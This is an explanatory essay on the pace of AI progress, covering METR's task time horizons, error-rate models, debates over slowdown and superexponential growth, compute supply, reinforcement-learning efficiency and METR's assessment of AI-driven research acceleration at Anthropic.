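If an agent can't repair its errors, and each step independently goes wrong with probability e, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it can complete half the time:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps at 50% success |
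|---|---|---|
| 98% | – | 34 |
| 99% | 1 point | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 points | 277 |

The length of task that AI can complete would double with each new model, while the gain on single steps would be half the previous gain. Someone who tested only single steps might therefore conclude that progress was levelling off.

Sinha and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested it with simple tasks. They gave each model the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

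Ord found that a continuous version of the formula fitted METR's original results about as well as METR's own curve did. In this version, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months at any success rate, which would explain why METR's 50% and 80% trends were almost identical.

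The constant-hazard model also implies that high reliability comes much later. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an AI system that can do a given task 99% of the time should appear nearly four years after one that can do it half the time. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the delay should be just under two years.

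For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the constant-hazard model and METR's curve agree well on short tasks but not on long ones. Under the constant-hazard model, with a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude should complete 24% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 33% and 11% on METR's curve. If METR's curve is right, its slower decline would suggest that agents can recover from some of their mistakes.

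### LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that language models had no long-term future in their existing form. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun reasoned that if each token has some chance e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability falls exponentially towards zero as answers get longer, and LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix the problem.

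The mathematics is correct, but how soon the failure comes depends on e, and the formula doesn't determine how low training can push it. To be right half the time on an answer of 100,000 tokens, a model can make at most about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. The argument also assumes that a model can't recover, but most word choices are not fatal, and reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back.

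Since then, the time horizon has grown from GPT-4's 4 minutes to about a working week. The practical conclusion from LeCun's formula, that language models would be stuck with short outputs, has so far been wrong. Models do still fail more often on longer tasks, and the formula predicts that any fixed error rate leads to failure at some length.

In 2026 Ord reversed the earlier conclusion that agents have a fixed error rate, and wrote that their hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Ord was responding to Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated the parameter at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less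 likely to fail in the second, and that the risk falls more steeply for people.

Zhao shows that METR's success curves can't establish that an agent's hazard, its rate of failure, falls as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half the tasks, and with every 8 hours on the other half. Overall, it completes 58% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for every task, it would complete only 1% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, almost all from the easier half. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task.

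GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which shows that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs of METR's tasks to correct for these differences, and concluded that the hazard rises during a task. The correction assumes that longer tasks aren't harder per minute.

Direct experiments also suggest that longer tasks raise the error rate. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning models didn't. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao found that the models were less accurate on the same first steps when the task was longer. The largest single cause was the longer lists in the prompt, which explained about half of the drop in accuracy for one of the models. In these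 cases, doubling the length of the task also raises the error rate e, so halving the original rate wouldn't quite double the length of task a model can complete.

### Will the doubling time keep shrinking?

Some people expect task length to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reason is that very long tasks may not require many new skills. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, because each action depends on the last. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and nobody would run a project of several years without doing so. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could act as managers and split larger projects among the rest. At the extreme, agents with finite ability could complete tasks of any length.

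Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. If agents do learn to divide long projects that cleanly, it may make more sense to stop calling those projects long tasks than to say that the horizon is infinite. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

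A second reason is that agents may get better at repairing errors as well as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs half of its errors. Its lasting error rate is 1%, and it can complete 69-step tasks half the time. If it halves both its errors and the share it fails to repair, its lasting error rate falls to 0.25% and the task length quadruples to 277 steps. But if both kept halving every seven months, task length would double every three and a half months. The pace would change once, much as METR measured, and growth would then be steadily exponential. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, while slower growth in computing power could lengthen it.

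The two kinds of growth are very hard to tell apart early on. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon grows 8-fold in one year and 512-fold in three. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows about 10-fold in one year and nearly 4-million-fold in three, and it becomes infinite after 40 months. The one-year forecasts differ by far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

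METR found that an exponential curve fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, a form of superexponential growth. The shorter doubling times since then are evidence against a single exponential for the whole period. But they are at least as consistent with a one-time change, such as the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, as with continuing acceleration.

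The speed-up is also less clear at 80% success, as the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A commenter there took this as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in the scenario *AI 2027*, which reaches four hours by the end of that year. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, about six months later, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold on the original tasks, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.7-fold. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but steady improvement in error repair should have lengthened both horizons.

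The records since GPT-5 don't show whether growth is getting faster. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 was 3.6 hours in August 2025, followed by 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and roughly 40 for GPT-6 Astra in September. These figures come from different sets of tasks, but they imply a doubling time of 3.4 months in the first half of the period and 4 months in the second, which looks like steady growth. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes both 6 and 24 hours. If the true figure was 6 hours, the doubling time fell from about 8 months to 2.6, and if it was 24 hours, the doubling time rose from about 2 months to more than 9.

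## What evidence points to a slowdown?

Since late 2024, people have repeatedly claimed that AI progress is slowing. Several of these claims were right about one way of improving models, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's time horizon has since shown a lasting fall in pace. The inputs to AI development provide better evidence for a future slowdown. The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, and developers can't keep repeating some of the increases in spending that produced recent gains.

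### Disappointment with larger models

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, had levelled off. At the time, nearly all training computation went into pretraining.

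OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reports were fairly accurate. People liked its writing, but OpenAI's smaller reasoning models were better at mathematics and programming. Within five months OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to software developers.

The reports were a poor guide to AI as a whole because developers had already found another way to use computation. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 set a record on the Epoch index in December 2024, and the record then rose faster than it had in 2023. Even the narrower claim that larger models are no longer worthwhile looks doubtful. Claude Mythos Preview, which brought an unusually large gain on Anthropic's own index, was probably much larger than its predecessor, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of that gain came from size.

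In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor responded to the reports in an essay called *Is AI progress slowing down?*. They thought it premature to declare the end of scaling. Industry leaders had switched within weeks from praising larger models to praising longer reasoning, and they took this as a sign that insiders couldn't see far ahead either. They expected longer reasoning to help most where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics, and were unsure how far it would help elsewhere. This prediction has held up well. They also argued that AI's economic effects depend more on products and adoption than on further gains in capability, which is a separate question from whether those gains are slowing.

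### The bear case of March 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis predicted more specifically that benchmark scores would keep rising but become a worse measure of general intelligence. On this view, a language model can solve problems whose solutions are in its training data and problems very similar to them, and a larger model simply has more templates. Ruthenis still expected the breakthrough needed for general intelligence in roughly 5 to 15 years, and predicted that, by default, it would kill everyone within a year.

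The prediction about long tasks has held up worst. Ruthenis thought language models were still about as bad at staying on course through a long task as they were in the GPT-3.5 era, and listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the releases that fit this view. The time horizon has since grown from about an hour for that model to about a working week. Even if models are only applying a larger set of templates, those templates now cover a great deal of software engineering.

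The prediction about reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that work reliably on fixed kinds of task but fail outside them, and not to generalise much beyond subjects where answers are easy to verify. Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary prose that human judges had to read and mark. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games also counts against the prediction, although a computer can still score those games. In the prediction's favour, METR's researchers had models design AI evaluations for them and found none of the evaluations useful. Models have clearly learned to handle some unfamiliar tasks, but they still do better on work that is easy to check than on work that needs judgment.

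In one case Ruthenis was too optimistic, predicting that models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though possibly not for years. By that point the best models were solving about 40% of the main problem set.

Ruthenis expected the evidence to rule out most rival views by the end of 2025. It didn't, partly because Ruthenis's central claim is hard to test. One reader complained that the results that would change Ruthenis's mind amounted to human-level AI, and another replied that a model could achieve some of them without reaching that level. If the current approach will never produce human-level AI, as Ruthenis claims, benchmark scores could still rise at any speed.

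### The reaction to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people saw it as proof that progress had stalled. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend on the Epoch index. The disappointment came largely from people comparing it with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released only four months earlier. The trend rises by 14 points a year, which is less than 5 points in four months. GPT-5 scored about 24 points more than GPT-4, which had come out 29 months before it, and would have looked like a large jump if OpenAI had released nothing in between.

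The launch also went badly. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models, with software that chose which one answered each request. That software failed for part of the first day, so many people got weaker answers than they should have. Others missed the warmer manner of the previous model, GPT-4o. Ruthenis had suggested in March that a more appealing personality makes a model seem more intelligent, and the reaction to GPT-5 suggests that a less appealing one makes it seem less intelligent.

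Ruthenis had also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the Epoch index, that required GPT-4.5 to score above 138, the midpoint between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning stood at about 135 when GPT-4.5 came out, so the prediction probably failed, though not by much. But the prediction was about ever larger pretraining runs, and GPT-5 wasn't one. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, so its release is weak evidence about whether a much larger model would have disappointed.

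### The AI100 report

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, meaning the use of ever more data and computation. The panel says scaling is now limited because good new training data is getting scarce and the computation behind the most advanced models has become too expensive. It thinks future gains will come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

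This claim is about methods and doesn't imply that capabilities will improve more slowly. Developers have been giving models more time to reason since 2024, and scores have risen faster over that period. The panel also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

The day before it appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch index. The trend line Epoch drew in September gives about 168 for that date. Some of the difference may come from Epoch's new statistical method, since GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in September to 169 in November. Epoch cautions that Fable's score is a single data point. The score is weak evidence of a speed-up, but such a result would be odd if the limits of scaling were already holding models back.

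The panel's point about cost is stronger. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year, and two more years of fourfold growth would take it to $640 billion. Spending growth has to slow at some point, whatever happens to the models.

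### Is the supply of computing power slowing?

The best evidence of a slowdown that has already happened comes from AI chip sales. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth in 2023 was unusually fast because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the success of ChatGPT. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin.

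Three weeks later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

One difference between the figures is that the October one measures growth in quarterly chip sales, whereas Li's measures growth in the total capacity of all chips sold so far. After a surge in sales, total capacity can grow faster than sales for a while, but its growth rate then drifts towards that of sales. This seems to be happening, as Epoch AI estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, and Li puts its growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold.

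The larger difference is in what counts as capacity. Epoch AI usually measures a chip by its peak number of simple arithmetic operations per second, relative to an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million count as 2.3 million H100s. But running an agent also depends on how quickly chips move data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains how memory speed limits how fast models write. A model can process all the words in a prompt at once, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it reads. But it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to reread the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for the conversation so far. The parameters of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion of them, take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so each pass takes at least 0.87 milliseconds,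 and writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds. The rack can serve many users in the same pass, but each user's stored results add more data to move.

Agents make this worse because they work with very long inputs. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's latest-generation Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The estimate was 20 billion with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

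Li's measure therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have much better memory and communication. If no old chips went out of use, the year's new chips added 1.6 times the previous arithmetic capacity and 3.6 times the previous capacity to run agents, so they must be able to run about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as the older ones. That advantage raises the growth rate only until new chips make up most of the total. To sustain the higher rate, each generation would have to improve on the last by a similar factor, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

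The faster figure may matter more for judging AI progress than it first appears. Reinforcement learning consists largely of models writing out attempts at problems, so it needs much the same hardware as running agents. But developers have to share that hardware with their customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing very roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply.

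The leading companies have so far avoided the effects of the slowdown in chip sales by taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This can't go on indefinitely, because a company that had a tenth of the world's AI computing power and kept growing fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, would need all of it in just under five years.

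### Did reinforcement learning use up its cheap gains?

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work on agents' failure rates was discussed earlier, accepts that reasoning models brought impressive gains. But he argues that the way developers achieved them will soon become too expensive to continue.

Part of his argument concerns how much a model can learn from each attempt. In pretraining, a model predicts a token and then sees the right one, so every token teaches it something. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, it writes thousands of tokens and then learns only whether the final answer was right. If the model succeeds with probability p, the information in that verdict is

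H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When reinforcement learning tells a model only whether it succeeded or failed, each attempt provides at most one bit of information on average, the amount in a fair coin toss. It provides that much only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, it gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails still gets at most one bit.

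However, some bits of information are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns facts and phrasing, while the grade on an attempt in reinforcement learning measures the skill that developers want. Developers can also give partial credit, for instance by counting how many tests a program passes. The calculation is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how much capability that compute adds.

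In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Roughly a hundred times more computation on each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while roughly a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Each tenfold increase in training therefore gave about half as much improvement as a tenfold increase in inference. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference, or two tenfold steps, would take four tenfold steps in training, or 10,000 times as much. This number is very sensitive to how one reads the charts. Gains of 60 points for inference and 33 for training imply 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times as much training.

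Developers could make increases of this size at first because they had been doing so little reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 |
| 100-fold | 2 |
| 1,000-fold | 11 |
| 10,000-fold | 101 |

The first hundredfold increase only doubles the total, but the next one multiplies it by fifty. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but if the model has to write 30 times as much to reach an answer, every answer costs about 30 times as much.

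Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It disputes how long the cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two thirds in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

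Epoch AI also thinks Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their computation axes and only a few points each. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In one study, which used much less computation, an improved method more than doubled the slope. If o1's slope had been twice as steep, matching a hundredfold increase in inference would have taken a hundredfold increase in training rather than a 10,000-fold one.

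Epoch's first point doesn't fully answer Ord. Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but the next advance may again need much more computation per answer. As a rough estimate, if costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, they would offset a hundredfold increase in inference in two to three years. Developers who wanted to go faster would have to charge more or find the gains elsewhere. The fall in costs may also slow, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, according to Epoch, and may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

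The record on the Epoch index rose from about 150 in the autumn of 2025 to 174 a year later, so the limits Ord described had not yet slowed measured progress. His point about cost could still hold, because the index doesn't measure how much each answer costs. The record could keep rising while fewer and fewer people can afford the best results on the day a model comes out.

### What would slower growth in computing do?

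*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) contains the most explicit forecast of a slowdown. Its model links two trends that looked steady from 2019 to 2025. METR's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training was growing exponentially.

The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training computation and A reflects better algorithms. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use computation E, and that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better:

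growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here k, λ and β are positive constants. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon does too. A's growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Algorithms therefore improve at λ/β times the growth rate of computation for experiments.

Finally, suppose that experiments and training keep the same shares of total computation, which grows at rate g, and that a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

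growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to g, the growth rate of computation, so halving g halves it. Slower growth in computation leaves developers with less for training and also slows their discovery of better algorithms.

These are continuous growth rates, so going from quadrupling every year to doubling every year halves the rate. The paper puts γ at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which together imply that each doubling of computation yields about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon.

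| Growth in computation per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 6.8 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 10.3 months |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months |

The first row is close to what METR measured up to early 2025.

To test the assumption that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect computation. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line as computation increased about 10,000-fold, with a similar slope in both families. The researchers don't consider the test decisive. It covered only two families, they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

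The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030. In these projections, computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. If each doubling takes 6.8 months longer than before, a milestone two doublings into the slow period arrives about 14 months late, and one six doublings in arrives more than three years late.

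The delays also depend heavily on whether the flattening at the top of the line is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

According to METR's results, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has already roughly reached that milestone, a time horizon of one 40-hour week. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, even if growth in computing power had not slowed. The forecast was far too slow because the time horizon was already growing at roughly twice the old rate. Growth in the leading developers' computing power had not sped up to match. If that power was still growing about fourfold a year, each doubling of it now brought about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon instead of 0.89.

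This undermines the forecast's dates and its assumption of a constant relationship, but not the basic reasoning about computation. Something other than the amount of computation, such as better reinforcement learning, made each doubling of computation yield more progress. If the new relationship lasts, halving the growth rate of computation would lengthen AI's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. AI would still improve about as fast as it did from 2019 to 2024. If the gain from reinforcement learning was temporary, the old relationship could return just as computing growth slowed, and progress would slow much more sharply.

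The model's most disputed assumption is that only computation for experiments limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop applying if one began.

When the model also includes human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computation reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Ordinary hiring therefore makes little difference, but AI that does research could make a much larger one. With the same estimates, if effective research labor grew fourfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, it would make up for nearly two thirds of the loss when computing growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year.

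## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI that does research could make up for slower growth in computing power, and by late 2026 it had probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been until the previous autumn, and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Public evidence supports a speed-up at Anthropic, though perhaps a smaller one. The evidence that AI caused most of the speed-up is weaker, and Anthropic has kept much of that evidence secret, so outsiders can't check it. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own.

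### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews. The team also studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

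Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. The main evidence it could publish is a set of scores called AECI.

AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, also covers unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these benchmarks to Epoch's, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

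| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, plausibly 1.3–3 |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old pace. The 95% interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the form of the analysis. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

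METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

By a rough calculation from Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's models improved 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast after February 2026 as in the nearly two years before. Its best score rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 15 points a year. It then rose to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or about 25 points a year (21 if Epoch's change of method added three points). The calculation uses only three models, and it may exaggerate the change because Opus 4.6 was slightly below the industry's trend.

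Part of the apparent acceleration may also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The newer unreleased models don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect later research gave 1.69. On this reading, the pace has risen lastingly by about two thirds, and the rest of the apparent acceleration came from a jump that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

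### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

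The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show whether Anthropic's methods had begun to improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but because the details on bottlenecks are missing, readers have to take this largely on trust.

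Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Full publication might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

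Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. The public version described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

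The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

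### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

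METR was much more confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Extra computation had been one of the more plausible explanations for Mythos's gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, warned that the gains might be temporary if Anthropic had used more computation than its usual trend would predict. METR saw the company's computing data, so its conclusion is good evidence against this explanation for the year as a whole. As dprkay points out, it may not rule out an unusually large training run for Mythos itself.

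The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks the company gave them in October, by its own estimate.

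The timing casts some doubt on the view that AI caused most of the speed-up. Scores began to rise faster in October 2025, and METR thinks other factors played a large role then. If the pace has been constant since, those factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. But the scores are noisy enough to hide a more gradual change. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

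A rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger argues that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, which then led the field. The slope of Anthropic's public scores didn't change that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough to help much.

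This explanation fits the timing and GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026, which was almost exactly on Epoch's existing trend. OpenAI's researchers also have powerful agents, so if agents had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, we would expect some acceleration at OpenAI too. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it isn't clear why the benefit would have taken another eight months to appear. METR had also seen Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning when it made its guess. AI very likely contributed something to the speed-up, but the public evidence can't show whether its share was nearer 30% or 80%.

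### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers themselves about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the secret evidence.

This tenfold figure is a labor uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers do their own work, such as reading, thinking and writing, with AI than without it. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because large teams have to coordinate and some steps can't begin until others finish.

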